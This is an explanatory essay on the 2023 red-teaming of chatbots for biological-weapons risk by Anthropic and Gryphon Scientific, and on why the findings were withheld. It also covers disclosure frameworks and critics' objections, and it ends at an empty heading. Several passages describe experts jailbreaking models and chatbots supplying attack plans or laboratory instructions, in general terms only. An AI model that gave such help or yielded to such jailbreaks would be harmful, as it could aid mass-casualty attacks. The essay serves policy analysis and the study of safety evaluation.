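# Relying on undisclosed red-team findings to brief policymakers about AI biological risk

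## What were officials told in 2023, and what was kept back?

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and its contractor Gryphon Scientific, a US biosecurity consultancy, warned American officials that chatbots might soon help people make biological weapons. They based the warning on about six months of testing. The two firms released summaries of their findings but kept the test questions, answers and scores private, and Anthropic called the details highly sensitive. Some officials were told more in private, but everyone else had to judge the warning from the summaries.

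These chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and use them to write replies to users. Anthropic's chatbot is called Claude, and its rival OpenAI makes ChatGPT. The models generate text partly at random, so the same question can get a correct answer one time and an invented one the next.

Red-teaming means testing a model by deliberately trying to draw harmful output from it. In biology the testers are specialists, who know what to ask and can recognise a dangerous answer. Their tests show what a model can produce. This differs from uplift, which is how much better someone does at a harmful task with the model than with other resources, such as a search engine. A model may answer a hard question perfectly and still give no uplift if a library would have served as well.

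Developers add safeguards to keep a capable model from helping people who would misuse it. They can train it to refuse certain requests, filter conversations, and watch for users who break the rules. Users sometimes find wordings that get around these safeguards, which is known as jailbreaking. Any red-team result therefore depends on which safeguards were running. Gryphon's experts worked on a version of Claude without the monitoring and enforcement tools that Anthropic applied to the public version.

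The statements officials heard in 2023 usually combined a finding about existing models, a forecast about models two or three years away, and a policy request. Tests can directly support the finding, but the forecast also depends on an assumption about the pace of progress, and the request depends on a view of what government should do.

### The first tests and the box of test tubes

Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, publicly represented Gryphon's work. In his *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (2023), he said Gryphon began red-teaming Anthropic's models in February of that year, at Anthropic's request. Gryphon's staff, who held advanced degrees in virology or microbiology, wrote several dozen questions about the gaps in knowledge that keep would-be attackers from obtaining a working weapon. The questions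 covered every stage from planning to use.

Casagrande was briefing the White House by April. Bloomberg's podcast *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons* (2024), which relied on people who attended, placed the meeting in the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, next to the West Wing. Casagrande brought a black box, which he himself called a stunt. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) described it as slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube and holding a dozen test tubes whose contents, correctly assembled, could have caused a pandemic. The tubes held synthetic DNA, which commercial suppliers make to order and send by post. Officials learned that a chatbot had supplied the recipe, which startled them more than the tubes did.

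The public knows about that meeting only second-hand. The people in the room recalled a finding that a chatbot could tell a user what to obtain and what to do with it. The podcast contains no dated forecast from the briefing and no specific policy request.

Bloomberg's account of the box's origin is mistaken, or at least misleading. It says that Anthropic hired Casagrande, that his team spent more than 150 hours examining Claude, and that he put the box together because the results frightened him. *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, published by the New York Times in April 2026, reported instead that Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a lethal pathogen. He put the unassembled pieces into test tubes and packed them in a box, which a colleague took to a White House meeting on biological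 risks in 2023.

The newspaper did not name the colleague, but the year, place and contents all match Bloomberg's story, so the two reports almost certainly describe the same box, which Esvelt prepared and Casagrande carried. Esvelt used OpenAI's chatbot, so the box was not a result of the red-teaming of Claude. Anthropic gave the 150-hour figure in July as the total for the whole project, so it does not describe the work done by the April briefing, when the testing was only about two months old.

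### Amodei before the Senate

The most public version of the warning came on 25 July 2023, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified under oath before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he described the findings at "a very coarse level of detail" and offered interested senators a fuller private briefing.

Amodei wrote that certain steps in causing harm with biology require knowledge that nobody can get from Google or a textbook. Anthropic and its collaborators found that current models could fill in some of the harder steps, but only "incompletely and unreliably".

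Amodei's forecast went much further, warning that in two to three years there would be a substantial risk that models could fill in all the missing pieces if nobody put appropriate guardrails in place. He extrapolated from three trends: the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and the efficiency of training methods was doubling annually. Together, those rates imply growth of about six- to twentyfold a year in what Amodei offered as a rough measure of a model's power. That measure applies to AI in general, and the testimony contains no figures on how answers to the biology questions had improved as models grew.

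Amodei's policy requests were broader still. He wanted the United States to secure the AI supply chain, from chip-making machinery to the finished models on company servers. He also wanted new models to pass safety tests before release, with priority given to national security risks such as the misuse of biology, and he accepted that strict tests might slow AI development substantially. He asked for funding for the science of testing, which he thought immature, and suggested that NIST, the federal standards agency, oversee it. The biology study supports the request for tests fairly directly. It supports the supply-chain measures only when combined with his stated premise that hostile actors might steal a model, build their own, or adapt one that a developer had released openly.

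Amodei's forecast became less qualified during the hearing. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows that his spoken statement left out the condition about guardrails. Answering a question later, he described the biological risks as "likely to come in 2 to 3 years", whereas in his written testimony he had referred to a substantial risk. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing and had read the testimony beforehand, had already said that some witnesses put the most severe biological dangers two years away, and that it might be less.

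TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023) reported alarm in both parties, but none of the four senators who spoke in the first round of questions asked how Anthropic had tested its model on biology. They asked about elections, Google's stake in Anthropic, telephone fraud, privacy and musicians' livelihoods.

Amodei also told the subcommittee that Anthropic had briefed a number of government officials, "all of whom found the results disquieting". He did not name them or say what they had seen. It is unclear whether he was counting the April meeting. If he was, some of them may have been reacting to Esvelt's box, and so to ChatGPT, more than to anything Gryphon had found in Claude.

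### Anthropic's own account

The next day Anthropic published *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), a blog post that described the work in more detail. Over six months, Anthropic had spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts, about four weeks of full-time work for one person. The experts learned to converse with the model and jailbreak it through a secure interface built for the purpose. Anthropic also developed quantitative tests of the model's abilities but published no scores from them.

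Anthropic reported that current models could sometimes produce accurate, detailed knowledge at an expert's level. They did so often in some of the areas studied, but not in most. Larger models appeared more capable than smaller ones, and the company expected access to outside tools to make models more capable still. It concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up a malicious user who would otherwise have only the internet, and could enable them to do things they could not do alone. It judged both effects "likely small today, but growing relatively fast".

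Neither Amodei's written testimony nor his opening statement gave the senators the estimate that the present effect was probably small. The opening statement moves from the first signs of danger to "a grave threat to U.S. national security" within a few sentences. The estimate was a judgment rather than a measurement, since the same post lists a comparison with a search engine among the experiments Anthropic still wanted to run.

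Like the testimony, the post said the risks might become real in two to three years "rather than five or more". It directed its requests to a different audience, urging other developers to do the same kind of testing and to share what they learned with one another and with selected government agencies. Anthropic also wanted new, impartial third parties, equipped to protect sensitive information, to carry out national security evaluations. The post also reported that changes in training had "meaningfully" reduced harmful answers, and that automatic filters had made it harder to extract the long chains of accurate information an attacker would need. Anthropic had put both safeguards into its public model, but it gave no figures for either, so readers could not tell how much of the danger they had removed.

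Semafor published *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* in November 2023. The company declined to comment for the article beyond what it had already released, but Casagrande told Semafor that the models were much more capable in science than he had expected.

### Casagrande's written statement

The fullest description of the method came from the contractor. Casagrande submitted his statement on 6 December 2023 to a forum on AI risk convened by Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader. He limited it to a summary of what could be made public, but it included much more about the tests than Anthropic had disclosed in July.

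Because the models' answers vary, Gryphon asked each of its several dozen questions at least ten times. The models often made mistakes or fabricated material, but they answered almost all the questions accurately at least some of the time, and some critical ones nearly always. One member of the team, who had done postdoctoral research on a dangerous virus, judged that the models could match a postdoctoral researcher's knowledge in troubleshooting common laboratory problems. Casagrande thought the models might also help experienced scientists in areas outside their training.

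"At least some of the time" is a weak standard when a model gets ten attempts. A model that answers a question correctly only one time in five has about an 89 per cent chance of getting it right at least once in ten tries. Such a success shows that the model can reach the right answer. Whether that would help a novice depends on how often the model is right and whether the novice could tell a right answer from a wrong one.

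Gryphon also tested whether models were improving. Working with the developers, it asked versions that simulated the performance of models from several months or a year earlier more than a dozen questions, 10,000 times. (Casagrande's wording leaves unclear whether that was 10,000 times per question or in total.) The earlier versions were "significantly less able" to answer. This was the most direct public evidence that year for a forecast, because it tracked ability in the relevant subject over time, whereas Amodei had pointed to growth in computing. Casagrande did not say how large the improvement was, or whether it was speeding up or levelling off.

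Casagrande's timetable was shorter than Anthropic's. Amodei's window ran from mid-2025 to mid-2026, while Casagrande wrote that the next generation of models might arrive "as soon as next year", in 2024, and would be less likely to make the errors seen in 2023. He wrote that Gryphon would probably have concluded that the risk was low if it had done its study a year earlier, and that if it had waited another year, models that could truly aid misuse might already have been on the market.

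Casagrande was also franker about the limits of the work. He told the forum that red-teaming alone could not establish whether the knowledge was enough to enable an attack, or whether a chatbot was a better source of it than a search engine or a library. He described an experiment on this by the research organisation RAND, in collaboration with Gryphon, in which teams of similar experience planned a biological attack on paper, some with a language model and some with only the internet. The teams with a model did significantly better on the operational side of the plan, but there was no significant difference on the scientific side. Casagrande called the result preliminary because there were few teams. He suggested that the models had not helped significantly with the science either because they made too many errors to support a long technical programme or because the participants did not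 yet know how to use them well. He said the lack of any sufficiently large comparison was a major shortcoming of the work so far.

His requests were correspondingly modest. He argued for larger experiments, described the tests Gryphon was building so that developers could check their models continually, and called in general terms for concerted action while there was still time. He did not ask for a licensing scheme or controls on chips. Gryphon had also held workshops with more than 20 biosecurity experts to identify other kinds of misuse that developers should train their models not to assist.

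### What stayed private

A specialist who read all three documents could not repeat the tests or re-mark the answers. The documents omit the questions and the transcripts of the answers. They give no accuracy rates, either for the whole set or for any stage of the process, only phrases such as "almost all" and "nearly always". Neither firm said who marked the answers, whether a second expert checked them, or how complete an answer had to be to count as accurate. The firms also did not identify the model versions they tested. Casagrande, whose firm worked with several developers, reported his results for leading models as a group, so a reader cannot be sure which results concern Claude.

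Much of this material must exist. Gryphon could not have compared older and newer versions without some tally of correct answers, and if it asked each question 10,000 times, it knew the rates to within about one percentage point. But nobody had yet run a comparison large enough to measure how much the model changed a real person's chances of success, so there was no reliable figure to keep back. A senator who accepted Amodei's offer of a private briefing might have learned what the model had been asked and how it had replied, but could not have learned how much more dangerous it made anyone.

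### The policy that followed

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that gave biology a prominent place. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed its provisions. Biden directed the Department of Homeland Security to assess how AI might increase chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and to recommend rules. He directed the Department of Defense to commission a study of AI and biological risk from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. Developers of the most powerful models had to report to the government, with a lower computing-power threshold for models trained on biological data.

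The provision on synthetic DNA had the most immediate consequences for laboratories. The White House science office was to write a framework for screening orders, and researchers with federal funding would have to buy from suppliers that followed it. Screening had been voluntary until then. CSET welcomed the change but noted that a lone attacker with no federal grant could still buy from suppliers that didn't follow the framework.

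President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026) reported that staff cuts early in his second term had also depleted the government's expertise in biological defence, and that the White House began to strengthen safeguards again in 2026.

Two days after Biden signed the order, Vice President Kamala Harris warned in a speech of "AI-formulated bioweapons that could endanger the lives of millions". The passage that reporters quoted did not say when such weapons might appear or whether the warning depended on what safeguards were in place. *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cited her words alongside warnings from heads of AI companies as evidence that senior figures shared the concern.

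It is hard to say how much of this the briefings caused. Riley Griffin, the Bloomberg reporter who learned of the box from officials, said her reporting suggested that the early briefings started a very large government effort to rethink biological risk. Her sources were in the room and remembered being alarmed, which is good evidence that the meeting made an impression. The rule on DNA orders also fits a box of mail-order DNA much better than it fits Amodei's testimony, which did not mention the subject. But Griffin cited no official who traced a particular provision to the briefings, and the rule has another obvious source, since biosecurity experts had been recommending mandatory screening for nearly two decades.

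Jason Matheny, who ran RAND, had mentioned similar concerns to the Senate on 8 March 2023, a month before Casagrande took the box to the White House. Leading AI companies promised to test for biosecurity risks, among others, in voluntary commitments that the White House announced on 21 July, four days before Amodei testified. His testimony cannot explain those commitments, though the private briefings might have contributed to them.

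The warnings did not settle the matter for people who had access to both firms, either. On 29 November the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security convened 51 participants, including staff from Anthropic and Gryphon and officials from the National Security Council and several departments. The centre's *Advancing Governance Models for Frontier for AIxBio* (2023), which gives its own views and not a consensus of the meeting, recommended immediate mandatory safety measures, while acknowledging that the extent to which models would lower the barriers to making biological weapons was "still unclear". It also recommended a permanent forum where companies, government and outside experts could share sensitive information, including red-team results, and the centre planned to spend part of 2024 trying to set one up.

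## Why were the details withheld, and which of them were dangerous?

Anthropic called the details of its findings highly sensitive but did not explain which of them were dangerous, or how. Some clearly were, since the test questions, the model's best answers and the wordings that got past its safeguards could all have helped an attacker. The danger is much harder to see in an overall accuracy rate, the name of the model version or an account of how the experts marked the answers. In 2025 the developers' own industry association said companies should normally publish details of that kind.

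### How true information can do harm

Researchers call this kind of danger an information hazard. The term comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) defines it as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The information can be as precise as a weapon's blueprint, but a general idea may be enough for people who can work out the details themselves. Sometimes they only need to learn that something can be done.

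Bostrom also described attention hazards, which arise when someone points out a danger that others would have overlooked, even if every fact involved is already published. An attacker has many possible ways to do harm and has to find one that will work. Experts who publicly discuss the most serious weaknesses do part of that search for the attacker, and they help more the better they are at identifying those weaknesses.

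*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two historical examples of harm caused merely by revealing that powerful countries took biological weapons seriously. When Western powers publicly renounced the weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan took this as a sign that they were useful, and later developed and used them in the Second World War. Decades later, American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme.

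Lewis and colleagues suggested judging how dangerous a piece of biological information is by how much it adds to what is already widely available, how many other pieces of information an attacker would still lack, and who the attackers are likely to be. The hardest piece to find is the most dangerous one to publish. Publishing an easy fact changes little if the attackers are few and sophisticated, because they will probably discover it themselves, but most of a large number of unskilled attackers might never work it out alone. The 2023 warnings concerned people with little training as well as experienced scientists, so on this reasoning even fairly simple facts could be worth withholding.

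### The case for caution

It would have been risky for the firms to publish even the subjects of Gryphon's questions without the answers. Together, the subjects form an expert's list of what an attacker needs to learn, and few would-be attackers could draw up that list themselves.

Publishing scores for individual questions might have been more dangerous. A novice often couldn't have told the models' correct answers from their invented ones, but a table of those scores would have shown which questions the models nearly always got right, and so which answers to trust.

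Confirming a weakness can also help an attacker. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability*, which concerns the tools that screen DNA orders, warns that proving in practice that a flaw could lead to a biological threat may be more hazardous than proposing the idea. The same reasoning applies to chatbots, because someone who only suspects that a model could help might give up after a few refusals, but would have a reason to keep trying if they knew that experts had got through.

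Removing the dangerous passages may not keep their contents secret. Casagrande reported that the kinds of misuse identified in Gryphon's workshops included using a model to work out what someone had redacted from a sensitive scientific document. Next year's models might be able to recover redacted text that no reader can work out today.

Publication is also irreversible, whereas a company that withholds a finding can still publish it later. Five years before he prepared the box of test tubes, Esvelt warned in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018) that one well-meaning scientist could irretrievably release dangerous technical information. He thought that even citing hazardous material that was already public added to the harm, so he left the citations out of the paragraph where he discussed it.

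Uncertainty about the danger strengthens the argument for withholding the details. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that underestimating a hazard usually has worse consequences than overestimating it, so people who are unsure should usually be more careful. The danger can also grow after publication as laboratory techniques become cheaper.

### The unilateralist's curse

The number of people who hold a secret also affects whether it gets out. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when several people can each release something on their own, it will be released too often, even if they all mean well. Suppose that publication would do more harm than good. Each holder estimates its value independently, some overestimate it, and the others cannot stop the most optimistic one from publishing.

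If each holder has a probability p of wrongly deciding to publish, the probability that at least one of N holders does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In one of their examples, the harm from publication equals the typical error in a holder's estimate (one standard deviation of a normal distribution). A single holder then wrongly decides to publish about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that somebody publishes is about 50 per cent with four holders and 82 per cent with ten.

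Anthropic had been sharing its findings with officials and other AI laboratories, so quite a few people could have disclosed some of them. Bostrom and colleagues recommended that people in this position discuss the decision with each other, hold a vote, or defer to an institution with authority over it. They advised anyone who cannot consult the others to disclose only if the benefits look large, and to require larger benefits when more people have the information.

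This advice is awkward for whistleblowers such as Daniel Ellsberg. He leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues raised this case and conceded that history does not clearly favour their rule. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses that concession to defend people who act alone.

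The argument also supports Anthropic less than it may appear to. Bostrom and colleagues assumed that every holder cares only about the common good, whereas a company also has a business to protect. They recommended shared decisions, which is different from leaving the choice to one developer. By the same reasoning, too little will be published if a developer, its contractor and a government agency can each veto publication, because the most fearful of them decides.

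### What secrecy costs

Bostrom observed that secrecy can backfire, because an adversary who notices someone trying to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. He also warned that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and that outsiders often have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on them.

Withholding details can also hide mistakes. Lewis and colleagues described a case from 2013 in which scientists reported what seemed to be a new type of toxin but withheld its genetic sequence, because no existing antitoxin appeared to work against it. This severely limited the number of groups that could look for a treatment. When other laboratories received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin did neutralise the toxin. The danger was smaller than the discoverers had believed, and withholding the sequence had made that harder to find out. Lewis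 and colleagues concluded that information that clarifies the size of a hazard is very valuable, and a chatbot's accuracy rate is information of this kind.

Withholding details also harms policymakers. *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a mentor who complained that advocates of biosecurity policies could not fully disclose their reasoning. Publishing the details later does not always solve this problem, since accuracy rates released in 2026 could not have informed the executive order that Biden signed in October 2023.

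By the end of July 2023, Anthropic had created much of the attention hazard itself, because Amodei's public testimony gave anyone who had not thought of asking a chatbot about biological weapons a reason to try. Each withheld detail was therefore dangerous only to the extent that it added to what Anthropic had already announced. A list of topics would still have guided an attacker much further than the testimony did.

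### The developers' reporting tiers

The companies later agreed on some general guidelines. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic helped to found, published *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* on 18 March 2025, about 20 months after Amodei's testimony. The guidelines cover red-teaming, standard sets of test questions, and studies of uplift, and the Forum presented them as the preliminary thinking of its member firms.

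The first tier is for the public. Companies should normally publish the research question, the general field, the broad study design, the participants' background and the study's limitations. The Forum also put the models tested, sample tasks, the method of analysis and the main findings in this tier. The findings should include accuracy on sets of test questions and the level of risk before and after the developer adds safeguards. Reports on these question sets should include one example, with anything hazardous removed.

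The second tier is for trusted networks, which can include government agencies, other developers and trusted researchers. Members would see complete threat models (detailed accounts of how an attack might proceed), in-depth methods and a full interpretation of the results. The Forum also put techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities in this tier, although many experts wanted developers to publish them.

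The third tier is private and covers ways to exploit a specific model, data that developers used to make a model better at biology, and private sets of test questions. This material would normally go only to those responsible for dealing with the risk, such as the developer, the evaluator and sometimes a government agency. The Forum allowed wider sharing of a model's weaknesses once the developer had fixed them, or after a set period such as 12 months.

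Alarming results can move an item to a more restricted tier. The Forum marked eight of its 18 categories as dependent on results, including the models tested, the method of analysis and the main findings. If a test shows that a model has a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk, the company should not publish the model's name. If a model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability at which stronger safeguards are meant to apply, researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk. Some experts want more openness when a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, so that outsiders can check the claim.

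This difference makes sense because attackers can learn more from a model's successes than from its failures. But it also means that the most alarming claims will tend to come with the least public evidence. The Forum left the decision to the researchers and companies involved.

RAND designed a more formal process for its own biosecurity research. In *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) proposed rating the probability and impact of misuse on five-point scales. The ratings together place a project in one of four categories, from no risk to critical risk, and an independent review body oversees the judgments. Atanda and colleagues acknowledged that their system still relies heavily on self-regulation, but a reviewer can challenge an explicit estimate of harm more easily than a general statement that something is sensitive.

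### Sorting the details of the 2023 study

Anthropic and Gryphon could not have followed these guidelines, which were written later. The tiers are still a useful standard, because developers wrote them and had little reason to make them too demanding. The table applies them to the 2023 study. An asterisk marks items that could belong in a different tier if the results were alarming.

| Detail | What the firms released | Tier |
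|---|---|---|
| Research question, field and broad design | Released | Public |
| Experts' background | Released in outline | Public |
| Limitations | Released, mostly by Casagrande | Public |
| Model versions | Withheld | Public* |
| Overall accuracy | Described only in words | Public* |
| Method of marking answers | Withheld | Public* |
| A sample question with the hazardous parts removed | Withheld | Public* |
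| Full threat model | Released only as an outline of stages | Trusted networks* |
| Scores and analysis for each stage | Withheld | Trusted networks* |
| Full set of questions | Withheld | Private |
| Wordings that defeated the safeguards, and the answers they produced | Withheld | Private* |

The most important omission from the public tier is the models' overall accuracy. If Casagrande's verbal description had included a percentage, a senator could have learned whether the models were usually or only occasionally right. An attacker would have learned very little, because a figure for the whole set identifies no pathogen or technique.

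Anthropic had judged that its models' present effect was probably small, which weakens any argument it might have made that its results were alarming enough to justify a more restricted tier. That judgment is closer to a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and some experts think such claims need more openness.

By 2025 Anthropic was publishing more results of this kind. Its *Strategic warning for AI risk* reported that the company's latest model had given novices some uplift over a comparison group without a model, but that even the best plan by a participant with the model contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Readers learned the direction of the effect and an important limit on it without seeing any part of the plans.

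The case for secrecy is much stronger for the questions and transcripts. The Forum's suggestion of 12 months suits wording that defeats a safeguard better than it suits correct answers about biology, because the wording stops working once the developer fixes the flaw, while the answers stay correct.

### Contracts, trade secrets and embarrassment

There are reasons other than danger to keep test results private. Test questions become less useful once they circulate, because later models may learn the answers in training. They can also be commercially valuable, and Gryphon's probably were, since it was building tests for several developers. Bostrom's list of information hazards includes losing intellectual property to a competitor, although that harms a firm and may even benefit the public. The Frontier Model Forum cited both proprietary concerns and misuse as reasons to keep training data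 private.

Bostrom's list also includes embarrassment. A developer might not want customers to know how easily experts got past its safeguards, or might not want to publish a low score that made its warnings look exaggerated. There is no evidence that either motive influenced Anthropic in 2023, but the phrase "highly sensitive" could cover commercial and reputational worries as easily as a threat to the public.

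An AI company hired David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who has advised the federal government on biological threats, to test a chatbot before its release. He told The New York Times that one evening in the summer of 2025 the chatbot gave him a plan for a biological attack, including points he had not thought to ask about. He asked the newspaper to leave out the pathogen and other specifics in case they inspired someone. He also declined to name the company because he had signed a confidentiality agreement with it.

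Naming the pathogen could have created an attention hazard. Naming the company is harder to classify. An attacker might have learned which chatbot to try, and the Forum advises against drawing attention to especially vulnerable models for that reason. But customers and officials would also have learned whose safeguards to question. Relman said that the company added some protections after his tests and that he considered them insufficient. Because the company was not named, readers could not ask it for its account.

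The company could release Relman from the agreement at any time, and doing so would put nobody in more danger if it had already fixed the problem. But the details of the attack plan would be unsafe to print even with the company's permission.

### The disputed transcripts of 2026

Experts who test chatbots also gave The New York Times more than a dozen conversations, some with models that anyone could use. Esvelt supplied several and held back others he thought too dangerous to share. He and other scientists worried that press coverage could guide attackers, but they hoped public scrutiny would push companies to make their products safer.

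Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disputed that the conversations were dangerous, saying they lacked the detail someone would need to cause harm. Google said its biologists had reviewed Esvelt's exchanges with its chatbot, Gemini, and found only harmless, publicly available information. It also said its newest models would no longer answer the more serious requests in the collection. An anonymous scientist had made one of those requests and received 8,000 words of laboratory instructions. The scientist said the instructions contained errors but could still have significantly helped someone with malicious intent.

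The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven specialists in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found some of the chatbots' suggestions "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, an expert on biological weapons, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could build a virus, but he worried about what experienced people might do with AI.

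Much of this disagreement arose because the companies considered whether a conversation contained enough for someone to act on, while Kuhn and Palacios were more concerned about people who already had most of the necessary skills. A transcript that is useless to a beginner could still save an expert some time. The people making these judgments also had their own interests. The companies were defending their products, the newspaper was suing OpenAI over copyright, and Esvelt had consulted for both OpenAI and Anthropic.

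Anthropic's position in 2026 is hard to reconcile with its secrecy in 2023. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at the company, told the newspaper that plausible-sounding text is very different from what a person would need to act. Sceptics could have made the same objection to the 2023 findings, which also rested on a model's written replies to experts. The two positions are consistent if the earlier answers were more detailed, or if Anthropic withholds anything that might be even slightly useful to an attacker. Only someone who had read both sets of transcripts could tell whether the earlier answers were more dangerous.

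## What could outside critics not check?

The most important claim in Anthropic's July 2023 post was that a malicious user with an unguarded model could work faster than with the internet alone, and could do things they otherwise couldn't. Outsiders could not check this, partly because Anthropic kept its results private and partly because nobody had yet run the comparison with enough people. The transcripts from 2023 would have shown what Claude told the experts, but not what a determined amateur could have found without it.

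### What a test would require

To test the claim, researchers have to time participants to see whether the model speeds them up, and count how many succeed to see whether it lets them do something new. For both, they need a comparison group that attempts the same task with the internet but without the model. Otherwise a success may show only that the task was easy.

The comparison group also has to try hard. Anthropic's experts spent more than 150 hours on the project, and almost any chatbot would look powerful compared with a group that gave up after an afternoon of searching the internet. The group's resources matter too, since people with textbooks and a university library will do better than people with only a search engine.

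Error rates matter because errors accumulate. Anthropic noted that causing harm often means stringing together many accurate pieces of information. Suppose a plan has ten steps and the user can't tell good advice from bad. If the model gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, it will get all ten right about 35 per cent of the time. If it gets each step right half the time, it will get all ten right about once in a thousand attempts. Casagrande's description, that the models answered almost all the questions accurately at least some of the time, is consistent with either accuracy rate, though the two imply very different levels of danger. This is only a rough guide, because real users would catch some mistakes.

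Anthropic and the experts began the project by defining how accurate a model's information had to be, and how often the model had to produce it, to be dangerous. They did not publish that standard, so readers could not tell how far the models fell short of it.

The word "small" was just as hard to interpret. A small effect could mean a few days saved on a project that takes years, or a doubling of a very low chance of success. An official would worry much more about the second if many people were likely to try.

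A reader would also need evidence that a lack of knowledge is what stops attackers. The Washington Times (2023) quoted Amodei telling the senators that the need for specialist knowledge is "one of the things that currently keeps us safe from attacks". His written testimony contains neither that phrase nor any evidence for the claim.

### 1a3orn's two tests

In early November 2023, days after Biden signed his executive order, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn published a long critique, *Propaganda or Science*, on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk. 1a3orn (2023) proposed two tests that any argument for restricting AI models on biological grounds should pass.

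The "principle of substitution" requires evidence that models can or will provide information that people can't easily get elsewhere. For example, stopping a chatbot from explaining gunpowder is pointless because people can read about it in an encyclopedia.

Under the "blocker principle", there should be evidence that lacking the information a model provides is a significant obstacle to making a weapon. Refined uranium is much harder for a terrorist to get than physics textbooks, so a lack of textbooks is not the main obstacle to making an atomic bomb. 1a3orn argued that if knowledge made up only 0.1 per cent of the difficulty of making a biological weapon, a model could remove only that 0.1 per cent.

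This last example is a little misleading because it adds up the difficulty of each stage. An attacker has to succeed at every stage, so the chances multiply. If half of all would-be attackers fail for lack of knowledge, a model that supplied it could double the number who succeed, however hard the laboratory work is, but the total might still be tiny. Applying the second test properly requires knowing how often missing knowledge stops people and how often everything else does, and in 2023 nobody had good figures for either.

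Outside critics had historical cases and expert opinion, which supported different conclusions. One overview of AI and biological misuse suggested that the biological weapons programme of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, may have failed partly because its lead scientist lacked some of the necessary knowledge. 1a3orn considered this speculation, and cited a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute who thought that developing a working weapon was a far greater obstacle than learning the basic science.

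1a3orn considered the two tests a minimum. Lawmakers would also have to weigh lost benefits, such as faster progress on cancer, against the size of the added risk.

### Where the citations led

To see how well the published evidence met these tests, 1a3orn followed the biological citations in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argued that some future models would be too risky to release openly, at least at first. Anyone can download an openly released model and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. The paper gave biological weapons as one of several reasons for caution, along with cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation.

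In one passage they quoted Anthropic's post, including the judgment that the effects were "likely small today". In another they wrote that red-teaming of Claude 2 had "identified significant potential for biosecurity risks". 1a3orn traced their two references for this claim to the same Anthropic post and to a Washington Post article about Amodei's testimony.

Anthropic's post and Amodei's testimony summarise the same study, so the two references count as one piece of evidence. The second passage also leaves out the word "small" and identifies the model that the biosecurity experts tested as Claude 2, which neither the post nor Amodei's written testimony does.

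The policy paper's references to Anthropic's statements led to data that, in 1a3orn's words, "no one outside of Anthropic can even see". This slightly exaggerates, because Gryphon had done much of the testing and Anthropic was briefing officials and other AI laboratories, but it was true for anyone who had only the paper and its references. 1a3orn still rated Anthropic's statements the best evidence in the set, and called them "more than zero evidence" that future open models could add to the risk.

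Other citations were weaker. Seger and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's GPT-4 could re-engineer known harmful biochemical compounds. The closest statement 1a3orn could find in OpenAI's report was that the model had re-engineered some compounds that were publicly available online, which is little evidence that it offered more than the internet did.

Much of the remaining evidence came from a single classroom exercise by Soice and colleagues, including Esvelt, the scientist who prepared the box of test tubes. According to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), three groups of three or four students with no scientific training used chatbots to explore how someone might plan a biological attack. No students did the same task with a search engine. Seger and colleagues cited the exercise twice, and the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, cited it as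 evidence that chatbots could give people step-by-step instructions.

After a few Google searches, 1a3orn concluded that even a non-expert could easily find most of what had alarmed the researchers. This was not a fair comparison, because 1a3orn had already read the results and knew what to search for.

1a3orn also noted that Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, had supported several organisations in the trail, and suggested that it might be paying for research that would reach the same conclusion whatever the facts were. A commenter who had worked for one of its grantees could recall only one time when the funder had asked the organisation to work on something specific. According to another comment, the researcher whom 1a3orn had cited on the other side was based at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Open Philanthropy had also funded.

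The complaint about method is more persuasive than the one about money. 1a3orn argued that an experiment can support a conclusion only if it could also have produced evidence against that conclusion. The students' exercise could not have shown that chatbots were no better than a search engine, because nobody used a search engine. 1a3orn did not extend this criticism to Anthropic's study, because outsiders knew nothing about its data.

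### Casagrande's concession

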